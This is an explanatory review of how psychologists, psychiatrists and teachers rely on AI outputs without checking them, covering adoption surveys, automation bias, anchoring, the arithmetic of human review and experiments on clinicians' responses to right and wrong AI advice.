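# Trusting AI outputs without verification in mental health care and education

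## What professionals use AI for, and what checking it means

Psychologists, psychiatrists, social workers, teachers and school officials increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of their work. Many write letters, worksheets or reports with a language model, an AI system that produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Others use a decision support tool, software that gives them a recommendation, score or summary but leaves the decision to them. In both cases, a person signs the note or enters the mark, and a patient or student bears the consequences if the output was wrong.

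Some invented but ordinary cases show what can go wrong. A psychiatrist has to decide whether a patient's low mood is depression or one phase of bipolar disorder, and a tool working only from the current symptoms suggests depression. Another psychiatrist asks a language model which painkiller to prescribe to a patient who takes lithium. If the answer is ibuprofen, taking it with lithium can raise the lithium in the patient's blood to a toxic level. A therapist uses an AI scribe, software that records a session and drafts the note, and signs a draft that has changed "I thought about stopping my tablets" to "client has stopped medication". A nurse in a clinic has to decide how soon to see a man whose earlier suicide attempt appears only in another hospital's records, and the clinic's suicide-risk program has not flagged him.

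A schoolteacher receives an AI-proposed mark of five out of ten for an essay whose argument is unusual but sound. A colleague receives an AI-drafted individualized education program (IEP), the plan that sets goals and services for an American pupil with a disability, and finds a reading goal in it for a child whose difficulty is arithmetic. Foo Law Lab (2025), a Georgetown University group that evaluates technical products, notes that these plans are legally binding. A university dean has to decide whether a student cheated after a detector flags the student's essay as probably machine-written.

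### Four kinds of output

The check required depends on what the software has produced. Checking a recommendation, such as a diagnosis, a drug or a mark, requires the facts of the case and a standard for judging them. A clinician checking a recommended painkiller needs the patient's medication list and a prescribing reference, and a teacher checking an essay mark needs the essay and the marking scheme.

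A score or alert is harder to check, because it often concerns something that has not happened yet or that nobody observed. The nurse cannot compare a suicide-risk score with the outcome, but she can compare it with an interview, the full record and what the family reports. The dean can look at the student's earlier drafts and ask the student to explain the argument. It also helps to know the system's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are true. Suppose that 10 patients in 1,000 will attempt suicide, and that a program flags 8 of them along with 92 others. Its positive predictive value is 8 in 100, even though it flagged most of the patients who will attempt suicide. The nurse can use that figure to judge how much weight an alert deserves in general, but not to identify which 8 of the 100 are in danger. The figure also does not account for the 2 patients the program missed.

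A professional can check a summary or transcript against the recording, the source documents or notes made at the time. Reading a summary on its own may reveal a clumsy or implausible sentence, but not what the summary has left out. If an AI scribe transcribes a word incorrectly, the mistake passes into its summary, so comparing the summary with the transcript won't catch it.

AI-drafted text mixes facts, references and judgements, and each needs its own evidence. In *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, Kuang, Pope and Zhang describe therapists who drafted session notes from generic prompts such as "therapy note, client struggling in marriage". Any detail in the note beyond those words came from the model and can be checked only against the therapist's knowledge of the session. Education Week (2025), in its coverage of special-education plans,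 reports that AI applications sometimes fabricate studies or misrepresent their findings, so a teacher who wants to cite a study has to find it and read it.

People wrote careless text before AI. The journalist Brandi Vesco quotes a mother whose son's plan arrived with another boy's name in it several times, because a teacher with more than 35 plans to write had copied and pasted. A fair comparison is therefore between an AI draft and what overworked people actually produce. Michigan Public (2026) mentions research from the University of Virginia and the University of Central Florida in which AI helped special-education teachers write plans, provided they used it appropriately.

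### Errors, reliance and verification

Verification means comparing an output with evidence from outside the system that produced it before acting on the output. Looking up a drug the output mentions counts as verification, but asking a chatbot whether it is sure or reading a draft for tone does not.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake, which van Zyl (2026) describes for clinical work in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when the psychiatrist prescribes the ibuprofen. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out, as when the nurse does not ask about past attempts because no flag appeared. Van Zyl defines commission errors somewhat more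 narrowly, requiring that the clinician already had information contradicting the advice. In practice, the professional could often get that information with a phone call but does not make one.

Anchoring, or staying too close to the first figure or opinion one sees, is a related problem that also occurs without AI. A teacher who would have given the unusual essay a seven may give it five and a half if she sees the proposed five first. She would truthfully say that she reviewed it, since she read the essay and changed the mark.

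Appropriate reliance means accepting AI outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning about a drug interaction. Whether reliance is appropriate depends on which outputs a professional accepts, so it can't be judged from the acceptance rate alone.

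To measure any of this, a researcher has to know which outputs were wrong. Researchers therefore often give participants a vignette (a written case, usually invented) and compare their decisions with a reference answer, which experts or a rule have set as the correct one. In a clinic or classroom, nobody has a reference answer when the decision is made, and for some diagnoses and many essay marks, experts would disagree about the correct answer.

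### How many use AI, and for what

The American Psychological Association found that 56% of American psychologists used AI tools in their practices in 2025, up from 29% the year before (KPBS, 2025). *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that the survey sampled 1,742 licensed psychologists who were treating patients, and that monthly use rose from 11% to 29%. Most of this use is clerical. Vaile Wright, who directs health care innovation at the association, told KPBS that psychologists mainly use AI for emails, homework assignments, some report writing and documentation. Only 8% used it for diagnostic support, according to *Psychologists' AI Use Jumps Even as Safety Concerns Rise*, a second-hand digest of the survey from Particle.news.

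A smaller American survey found a similar total. In October 2025 the National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* (2025) surveyed 528 people, mostly experienced psychologists in private practice. In the previous six months, 56.9% had used AI for work. Of the 294 users, 39.5% used it to answer work-related questions, 31.6% to write session or progress notes, and 21.1% to generate recommendations. The last two tasks put AI text in the patient's record or where it could affect treatment.

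*Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026) reports a survey of 1,077 psychologists, interns and students conducted in January and February 2026. About three in ten used generative AI at work daily or weekly, and more than a third had never used it at work. The most common professional use was finding information, acquiring knowledge and checking facts. Checking a fact with a language model can count as verification only if the fact came from a source other than that model.

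The figures for psychiatrists are less settled. More than 2,000 members of the American Psychiatric Association answered a survey in early 2026. The association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) reported that 26% used AI for clinical notes and 16% for administrative tasks. A later infographic on the same survey, *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), gives 20% and 12% without explaining the change. The survey therefore supports only a rough estimate for note-taking, between about a fifth and a quarter.

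For American teachers the estimates run from about half to 85%, mostly because the surveys count different things:

- The polling company Gallup questioned 2,232 public-school teachers in spring 2025. Six in ten had used AI for work that school year and 32% used it at least weekly, as Ash, in *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*, reports. Preparing lessons and making worksheets led the list of tasks.
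- The EdWeek Research Center found 61% in 2025, up from 32% in 2024, according to Langreo (2026).
- The research organisation RAND found 53% among teachers of core subjects in 2025, a figure that reached the blog post Colleges4us' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?*
- The marketplace TPT polled 11,500 educators around the world for 2026 and found 80%, but THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) shows that this includes 22% who had tried AI only once or twice.
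- The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, reached 85% by counting any of a long list of uses in class. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), in *Hand in Hand*, base this on 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12.

The Gallup figure is probably the best guide to ordinary use, because the company drew its sample from a probability-based national panel and asked about specific tasks. The CDT survey is more informative about decisions that affect individual students. In that survey, 45% of teachers reported using AI grading tools. Of the 275 special-education teachers, 57% had used AI to help with IEPs or with similar accommodation plans known as 504 plans, up from 39% a year earlier, although the wording of the question had changed slightly. 21% used it to write only the narrative part of a plan, and 15% used it to write a plan in full. Teachers may still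 have reviewed the fully AI-written plans line by line, so the 15% does not measure unchecked plans. But a missing check would matter most for these plans, and K-12 Dive reports that, in the CDT's view, a generic plan without significant teacher review would probably break federal law.

Most of these publications don't give a response rate, including those from the National Register and the American Psychiatric Association, Gallup's article and the CDT's report. Response rates can be low. In April 2026, the American Psychological Association invited more than 22,000 psychologists to take a survey on chatbots and mental health. It received 1,242 responses and reported a completion rate of 6.3%. People with strong feelings about AI, whether positive or negative, may be more likely to reply.

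### What professionals say about checking

In the National Register's survey, 96.6% of users said that they review or edit AI-generated content before official use. There are several reasons not to take this as evidence that unverified use is rare.

A psychologist can answer yes to this question after correcting a comma or skimming the text, without comparing it with anything. A yes also doesn't distinguish people who check every note from those who check only when they have time. Answering no is awkward, because psychologists know their profession expects them to review what they sign. And a clinician who read a fluent but wrong note and approved it remembers having checked it, and can't report the error they missed.

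The survey's respondents did admit to other poor practices. Some 13.3% of users said they had entered protected health information into AI tools, and 26.8% said they do not obtain informed consent before using AI with patient data, so they were not simply presenting themselves as model practitioners. But it is easier to remember typing a client's name into a chatbot than to remember a lapse of attention. What teachers say about AI marking can also differ from how they mark. Edit logs, or errors that a researcher has planted in the output, give much better evidence of checking than a questionnaire.

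Checking also uses up some of the time that AI saves, and saving time is a large part of its appeal. The National Register's users estimated that AI saved them an average of 3.89 hours a week, with a median of 2 hours. Gallup's weekly users estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours.

Schools give teachers little help with checking AI outputs. Only 17% of the teachers in the CDT survey said their training had covered how to monitor and check AI systems, for example by reviewing AI-assigned grades. In February and March 2026, Gallup asked 2,069 public-school teachers about guidance from their administrators. Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 18% had received formal guidance, and that 58% had received no guidance, formal or informal, on using AI for grading and feedback.

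### Trust and reliance

People who distrust AI don't necessarily check it carefully, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Kuang and colleagues describe trust in AI as the belief that a system can be depended on for the task at hand, meaning that it works well, is transparent and responds to the user's needs. Reliance is what a person does with the output. A tired therapist may think poorly of her AI scribe and sign its notes anyway, while a colleague who admires the same software may not use it because his clinic forbids it.

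In the National Register's survey, nearly 63% of respondents disagreed, at least somewhat, with the statement that they trust AI, yet 56.9% had used it for work. Even if all of the roughly 37% who were neutral or trusting had used AI at work, about a fifth of the whole sample must have used it while distrusting it, assuming that much the same people answered both questions. The survey does not show whether these users checked AI outputs more closely than the others did.

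Kuang and colleagues interviewed 18 licensed American psychotherapists for about an hour each between January and May 2025. They recruited through mailing lists, LinkedIn and personal networks, and 14 of the 18 had ten years' experience or less, so the study can show how some therapists think but not how common each view is. These therapists trusted AI when they controlled it and when a mistake would do little harm, as in brainstorming or drafting homework for a client. They trusted it less as the task came closer to clinical judgement. One participant refused to ask ChatGPT what was wrong with a client, saying "I rely on people for that."

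Session notes are hard to classify as low-stakes or high-stakes. The study's abstract lists documentation among the low-stakes tasks, but its results put official clinical documentation among the high-stakes ones. The therapists were also divided. Four of them used AI for documentation, and one described a tool that recorded the session and drafted a note for the therapist to edit. Another would not let a system record her sessions because she did not understand how it gathered and stored the information. Her objection was about privacy, so even a perfectly accurate note would not have answered it. A third said he trusted his note-taking tool because he could delete the transcript. Deleting it protects the client but also removes the most convenient evidence for checking the note later.

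The authors interpret the therapists' trust as resting more on confidence in their own judgement than on confidence in the software. The therapists believed that they could prompt it well, review its output and remove errors. Several worried that trainees might rely on AI before learning to write a note themselves. The interviews did not test whether experienced therapists would catch a wrong sentence in a plausible note, although their willingness to use AI depends heavily on the belief that they would.

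## Theory: why people miss errors, and when a check is worth making

Long before language models, engineers who automated factories and cockpits relied on experienced people to catch the machines' mistakes, and psychologists have spent decades studying why this fails. Their explanations overlap. A tired teacher who accepts a proposed mark may be saving effort, deferring to the software and anchoring on its number all at once. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, points out that researchers still poorly understand how such biases interact. The strength of automation bias also seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

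### Effort and attention

Checking an AI output takes more work than accepting it, so people who want to save effort will tend to accept it, particularly if rejecting it brings them an extra task. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Half of the participants only had to say that a figure was wrong, while the others also had to type in the right one.

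The participants who had to type a correction objected less often and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics, attitudes and time spent. So the extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object, whether or not they had reason to. A psychiatrist who must write a justification for each software recommendation they reject has similar extra work to do.

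The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. If the same holds for therapy notes, a therapist will notice a misspelt drug name much more readily than a wrong explanation of why the client stopped taking the drug.

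A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Among the 1,230 people who had answered a survey about AI beforehand, those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. The experiment had no group working without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have done better with the tables alone.

People also miss errors because their attention lapses, especially when a system is reliable. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She argued that operators also stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Factories tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People may likewise tick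 a box marked "I have reviewed this note" without taking in what the note says.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later experiments and found that people pay less attention to an automated system when other tasks compete for it. This happens to both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. Beck and colleagues varied their AI's early record, making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this had no effect on how people treated the rest. But three figures are a very short record compared with six months of good notes from an AI scribe.

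*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Mosier and Burdick, describes an experiment on how a monitoring aid affects vigilance. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond, but it stayed silent for 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. The aided students' misses are called omission errors. The gauges showed both groups the same information, so the aided students could have noticed the events, but they had stopped looking as carefully.

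### Authority, anchoring and shared responsibility

In six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Skitka had told the students that these instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not. They still followed the wrong instruction 3.92 times out of six on average, and almost a quarter of them followed it every time. The students even underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. A disclaimer saying that "AI can make mistakes" therefore probably does little on its own.

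Skitka distinguishes two causes of such an error. A person may never look at the gauge, or may look at it but give it less weight than the aid. Putting a patient's medication list beside an AI recommendation could therefore help a psychiatrist who wouldn't otherwise open the list, but not one who sees lithium on it and assumes the software has taken it into account.

People defer to some outputs more than others. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) describes research by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who found no general tendency to follow an algorithm. However, their participants followed its negative advice more readily when it concerned a member of a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also ran their own hiring experiment with 260 people, some of whom saw scores biased against certain applicants. About 60% of that group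 did not notice the bias, even when asked about it, although the group as a whole changed more scores than participants who saw unbiased ones. A dean may likewise accept a cheating flag against a student she already suspects but question the same flag against one she trusts.

Anchoring needs no deference at all, since a number can pull a judgement towards it even if the person doubts its source. Researchers measure this pull as the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final judgement covers. For the teacher who moves from seven to five and a half after seeing a proposed five, it is:

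weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (5.5 − 7) / (5 − 7) = 0.75

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely. A weight of about 0.5 is generally sensible if the advice is well meant and independent of the person's own estimate. People go wrong when they give bad advice the same weight as good advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI estimate shown. The AI estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on it less. The AI improved performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement at a rate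 of about 7%. The researchers could detect this only because the experts had already judged the images alone. A teacher who sees an AI's proposed mark before reading an essay has no independent mark of her own to compare it with.

People also take less responsibility when they share it. In Skitka's first experiment, students who made more errors were also more likely to say that the aid let them off-load responsibility. In her next experiment, she tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and found no significant difference in omission or commission errors. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so the result applies best to a busy colleague, such as a supervisor who countersigns notes between appointments. The supervisor may assume that the trainee compared the note with the session, while the trainee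 may assume that the supervisor will catch anything serious.

Some students in this experiment received an explanation of omission and commission errors before they started. On average, they followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. One plausible reason is that forewarned students can check an instruction when they receive one, but nothing prompts them to check when an event goes unannounced.

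### Fluent text

Skitka's aid gave short commands, whereas a language model writes full paragraphs with reasons, often in the tone of a competent colleague. A person's good professional prose is a fair but imperfect sign that they know the subject, because it takes knowledge to produce. But a language model can write just as smoothly about a drug interaction that doesn't exist.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. People with access to AI advice almost stopped declining, even though the advice was usually wrong, and they became more confident while making more errors. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but gave fewer correct answers, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given. The researchers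 suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to respond. The results fit that explanation, but would also fit simple deference to AI or the convenience of having any answer at hand.

Paying people for accuracy partly restored their willingness to say that they didn't know, whereas Beck and colleagues' bonus had no effect. The two results may be compatible, because payment can lead people to use knowledge they already have, but few of Beck's participants had the knowledge needed to catch the emissions errors they missed most often.

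*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after the AI was removed. A clinician who checks only the drafts she feels unsure about is therefore relying on a feeling that the drafts themselves may have distorted.

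### How many errors remain after review

Review removes some errors and adds others, because reviewers sometimes "correct" an output that was right. Let *a* be the chance that an output is right, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches and corrects a wrong one, and *o* the chance that the reviewer wrongly overturns a right one. An output can end up wrong in two ways. Either it was wrong and the reviewer failed to correct it, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − d), or it was right and the reviewer overturned it, which has probability a·o. Adding the two gives:

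error rate after review = (1 − a)(1 − d) + a·o

The figures in the rest of this calculation are illustrative. Suppose a clinic reviews 1,000 outputs, 95% of them right, and its staff catch 40% of the errors and overturn 2% of the right outputs. They correct 20 of the 50 wrong outputs but spoil 19 of the 950 right ones, which leaves 49 errors, compared with 50 if there had been no review. At two minutes per output, the staff spend more than 33 hours to reduce the total by one error.

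A more accurate tool makes the same reviewers harmful:

| Illustrative case, per 1,000 outputs | Errors left uncorrected | Errors added | Total after review | Total without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.95, d = 0.4, o = 0.02 | 30 | 19 | 49 | 50 |
| a = 0.99, d = 0.4, o = 0.02 | 6 | about 20 | about 26 | 10 |
| a = 0.99, d = 0.9, o = 0.001 | 1 | about 1 | about 2 | 10 |

In the last row, hypothetical reviewers compare each output with the patient's record and overturn it only when the record contradicts it. Review can still help with a very accurate tool, but only if reviewers rarely overturn correct outputs.

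Review reduces the number of errors only when (1 − a)·d is greater than a·o. With the clinic's first set of reviewers, it stops doing so once the tool is right more than about 95.2% of the time. When 95% of outputs are right, there are 19 right ones for every wrong one, so a rise of one percentage point in wrongful overturning cancels a gain of 19 points in detection. In Beck and colleagues' study, having to type a correction lowered both detection and wrongful overturning, in a task where more than half of the scored figures were wrong. The drop in wrongful overturning would matter much more with a tool that is usually right.

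The formula treats *d* and *o* as fixed, which they probably aren't. If people check less carefully as a tool proves reliable, *d* falls as *a* rises. A better tool may also make fewer obvious mistakes but still make the conceptual ones that people rarely catch. Reviewers who come to trust it may overturn fewer right outputs too, so the net effect is hard to predict without measuring it.

Counting errors also assumes that they are equally bad. In the second row of the table, reviewers correct 4 errors and add about 20, so review is still worthwhile if each error they correct would have done more than about five times as much harm as each one they add. Checking painkiller recommendations could easily meet this condition, because a corrected error may save a patient on lithium from poisoning, while a wrongful override usually means that someone who could have taken ibuprofen gets another painkiller.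 With suicide-risk flags, the errors that reviewers add can be the more harmful ones, because dismissing a correct flag may leave a patient without help. A clinic with limited time would do better to check the outputs whose errors are most dangerous than to skim all of them.

### Alerts about rare events

When an event is rare, most alerts can be false even if the system looks accurate. Suppose a program screens 10,000 students, 50 of whom are at risk of seriously harming themselves. It flags 80% of the at-risk students (its sensitivity) and correctly does not flag 95% of the others (its specificity).

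The program flags 40 of the 50 students at risk and 5% of the other 9,950, or about 498. Of roughly 538 alerts, 40 are true, so the positive predictive value is about 7%. Most alerts are false because students who are not at risk outnumber those who are by 199 to 1. Real alert figures from schools also depend on what a school counts as a true alert.

A flag in this example still raises a student's chance of being at risk from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 13. That is enough to justify talking to the student, but not taking drastic action without that conversation. Ignoring the flags would be just as wrong. A counsellor who dismissed every one would be right about 93% of the time but would fail all 40 students whom the program had correctly identified.

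Suppose the counsellor instead interviews every flagged student, and her interviews correctly identify 90% of those at risk and clear 90% of the others. She is left with 36 students who are at risk and about 50 who are not, so the share of true cases rises from 7% to about 42%. This calculation holds only if her mistakes are independent of the program's. If she reads the alert first and then hears confirmation of it in whatever the student says, the interview adds much less. Interviewing flagged students also won't find the 10 at-risk students the program missed, so someone has to notice them in another way.

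### Why mental health care and education are hard to check

The participants in the annotation experiment had the source table in front of them, and experts had already settled the right answers. Therapists and teachers often have neither advantage. If two experienced examiners would give the same essay a five and a seven, a teacher who changes the AI's five to a seven has either corrected an error or introduced one, depending on which examiner supplies the reference answer. A school in this position can't work out *a*, *d* or *o*, so it doesn't know whether its review helps. Some outputs do have a factual right answer, such as whether a client said that she had stopped her medication.

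Feedback is often late or never comes. Bainbridge argued that operators develop the knowledge they need in unusual situations only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. The nurse who decides that a man can wait may not hear what happened to him for months, if at all. If she sends him to hospital and he survives, nobody can tell whether the admission saved him or was unnecessary. A teacher who marks an essay too low usually finds out only if the student complains. People can therefore repeat a mistake for years and grow more confident in it. Bainbridge also worried that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had gained by doing the work manually, which later operators would lack. Some therapists similarly fear that trainees will never learn to write a note themselves.

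Errors also spread from one record to another. If a therapist signs the note saying "client has stopped medication", the sentence may be copied into a referral letter, then a hospital summary, and then another AI tool's summary of the whole file. A psychiatrist who sees it in three documents may take it as well established, although all three go back to one mistranscribed remark. Comparing the documents would not reveal the error, so the psychiatrist would have to ask the patient.

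Patients and students are often best placed to spot such an error, but they often never see it. A patient may not know that a risk score exists. A student sees the final mark but not the proposed mark that lowered it, and a student accused of cheating may see the detector's percentage but have no way to examine how it was produced. Parents do receive special-education plans and can easily spot another child's name in one, but an unsuitable reading goal written in confident professional language is harder to challenge.

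### When the person is the weaker judge

Professionals also make mistakes without AI, so overriding it more often will make their decisions worse when the system performs better than they do. Skitka's first experiment is evidence of both this risk and automation bias. On the 88 events for which the aid was right, students with the aid responded correctly 83.03 times on average, and students without it 71.85 times. On the other 12, subtracting these figures from her overall totals gives about 5.6 correct responses with the aid and 11.8 without. Overall, the aided students did better, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68.

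Bainbridge argued that human review is an awkward safeguard when a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for a decision. The company can't then expect people to use that same judgement to tell which of the computer's decisions are wrong, so the person monitoring it "has been given an impossible task". She also cited a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

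Under-reliance is a real risk. Beck and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and others showing that people turn against algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms outperform humans overall. Some radiologists have also given AI advice too little weight. A teacher who catches one absurd mark may start to distrust a marking tool that is more consistent than she is.

The objection depends on evidence that the tool is better at the specific task, with similar patients or students. Collecting that evidence requires reference answers, which many decisions in therapy and teaching lack. A tool that is better on average can also be worse in a particular case, because the professional may have information that the tool lacks. If the nurse learns from the man's sister that he tried to kill himself last year, she has good reason to override a low risk score. But if she overrides a high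 score because he seems cheerful, she is relying on an impression that may be less accurate than the program.

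## Experiments with clinicians making mental health decisions

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave antidepressant prescribers some correct and some incorrect advice to test for both over-reliance and under-reliance.

### Choosing an antidepressant

The 220 participants all prescribed antidepressants in the United States, and 195 of them worked in psychiatry. They had typically been prescribing for about ten years. Each worked through 17 short cases online, which repeated five vignettes with different names and ages. Every vignette described a patient with depression who had already tried one drug without success and had a medical condition that made certain others a poor choice, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

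In five of the cases, the clinicians chose a drug on their own. In the other twelve, they saw a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model, software that makes predictions from patterns in past data. The researchers had prepared these recommendations themselves; eight were right and four were wrong. They attributed each one to a different model so that participants wouldn't form an overall view of the tool's accuracy.

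Five specialists in psychiatric drugs supplied the reference answers by rating 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice. The researchers used the most common rating. A participant's accuracy is therefore an average score between 0 and 1, not a percentage of correct answers.

The clinicians scored 0.357 working alone, 0.384 with right advice, and 0.299 with wrong advice. The drop after wrong advice was statistically significant, but the rise after right advice could have been due to chance. Across all twelve cases with advice, they averaged 0.356, almost the same as without it. Someone who always prescribed what the tool recommended would have scored 0.667.

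The clinicians both over-relied and under-relied on the tool. Wrong advice lowered their scores by an average of 0.058 points, so some of them must have accepted recommendations they would have avoided on their own. When the advice was right, accepting it would have earned a full point, but they averaged little more than a third of a point.

Below the main recommendation, the screen also listed four alternatives that the experts considered reasonable. In the wrong-advice cases, the researchers replaced only the top drug. If "reasonable" meant at least a fair choice, a person picking at random from the five listed drugs would have averaged at least 0.6 with right advice and 0.4 with wrong advice. The clinicians scored lower in both conditions, so they must often have chosen drugs that weren't on the list.

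These figures also show how accurate a tool would have to be before it helped. If a share *p* of its recommendations is right, and clinicians react as they did here, their average score is:

score with advice = 0.384p + 0.299(1 − p)

The score with the tool equals the unaided score of 0.357 when *p*, the share of correct recommendations, is about 0.68. The simulated tool was right 67% of the time, so its good and bad effects cancelled out. A tool that was right 95% of the time would raise the score only to about 0.380, because correct recommendations helped the clinicians so little. In a real clinic, clinicians might rely more on a tool that had worked well for months. The experiment could not measure this because every recommendation seemed to come from a new model.

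Experienced prescribers scored only 0.357 unaided, partly because the reference answer was strict. Several antidepressants may suit the same patient, all five experts came from the north-eastern United States, and participants could not choose a combination of drugs or a talking therapy. Experts elsewhere might have defended some of the low-scoring choices. These limitations matter less for the comparison between conditions, because every condition used the same five patients and the same ratings.

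The clinicians' confidence hardly changed, averaging 3.67 on a five-point scale without advice, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. They rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 against 3.52), so they had some sense that something was wrong. But a psychiatrist who looks up a drug only when she feels unsure would seldom have done so because of these errors.

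### Explanations and familiarity with machine learning

Designers often hope that explaining a tool's recommendations will make it safer. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by showing the same recommendations with different explanations or none. A placebo explanation stated only that the recommendation was "based on patients' ICD-9 codes", the codes that hospitals use for diagnoses. A feature-based explanation listed four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. A heuristic-based explanation gave prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient who can't sleep.

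| Explanation shown | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |

None of the explanations made a detectable difference when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the feature-based explanation lowered the score to 0.262, significantly below the 0.357 that clinicians achieved alone. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that this explanation was easy to accept because it was short. Another possible reason is that every feature it lists can be true even when the advice is wrong. A patient may have insomnia and have already tried a drug that didn't work, and a clinician who recognises both facts may not ask whether they support the recommended drug.

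The experiment gives good reason to distrust short lists of features as a safeguard, but only weak evidence that prescribing rules work better. The rules look safer in the table, and a rule at least gives the clinician something to compare with the case. But each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation with each type of explanation, and the differences between types were not statistically significant.

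Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar. Accuracy fell slightly as familiarity rose, because the tool was right twice as often as it was wrong, so ignoring it led to more errors. The more familiar clinicians were also more confident, and they rated the recommendations as more helpful even though they used them less.

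The 5% figure is odd, though. Eight of the twelve recommendations named the best drug, so a good prescriber who never looked at them would still match them fairly often. Picking at random from 24 drugs would produce a match about 4% of the time. Either these clinicians deliberately avoided the recommended drug or some of them did not read the cases carefully. Careless answering is a real possibility, because the researchers recruited through social media over two days and paid each participant with a $20 gift card. The correlation between familiarity and accuracy was also weak (−0.19), so it would be rash to conclude that teaching psychiatrists about machine learning makes them worse at using it.

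### Advice labelled as a colleague's

Jacobs and colleagues told every participant that the advice came from a machine. A 2023 Canadian experiment tested whether clinicians would respond differently to the same advice if it came from a person. The participants were 83 psychiatrists and residents (doctors still training in the specialty), most of them from one large psychiatric hospital.

The participants read notes from four appointments with an invented patient, Jane Smith, who had moderate depression and social anxiety. Each note came with a short summary and a treatment recommendation. The wording was the same for all participants, but the researchers told a randomly chosen group that AI had produced the summaries and recommendations and told the rest that Jane's own psychiatrist had written them.

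The researchers had also planted errors in some of the summaries and recommendations. For the first appointment, both were right. After the second, the recommendation was to lower the dose of a drug that was helping. The summary of the third left out Jane's side effects and serious pressures in her life, although the recommendation, a drug to treat the side effects, was right. For the fourth, both the summary and the recommendation were wrong.

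Participants preferred work they believed was a colleague's. On a five-point scale, they rated the summaries 3.48 on average under the psychiatrist's name and 3.07 under the AI label, with a similar gap for good and bad summaries. Correct recommendations averaged 3.61 under the psychiatrist's name and 3.13 under the AI label. Incorrect recommendations received similarly low ratings under both labels, 1.86 for the psychiatrist and 1.75 for the AI.

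These psychiatrists recognised a bad treatment recommendation when asked to judge it, whoever had supposedly written it. There is weaker evidence that a bias against AI disappears when the advice is plainly bad. The test of whether the label mattered less for wrong recommendations than for right ones was not significant (p = 0.079), and the wrong ones were rated so close to the bottom of the scale that there was little room for a difference.

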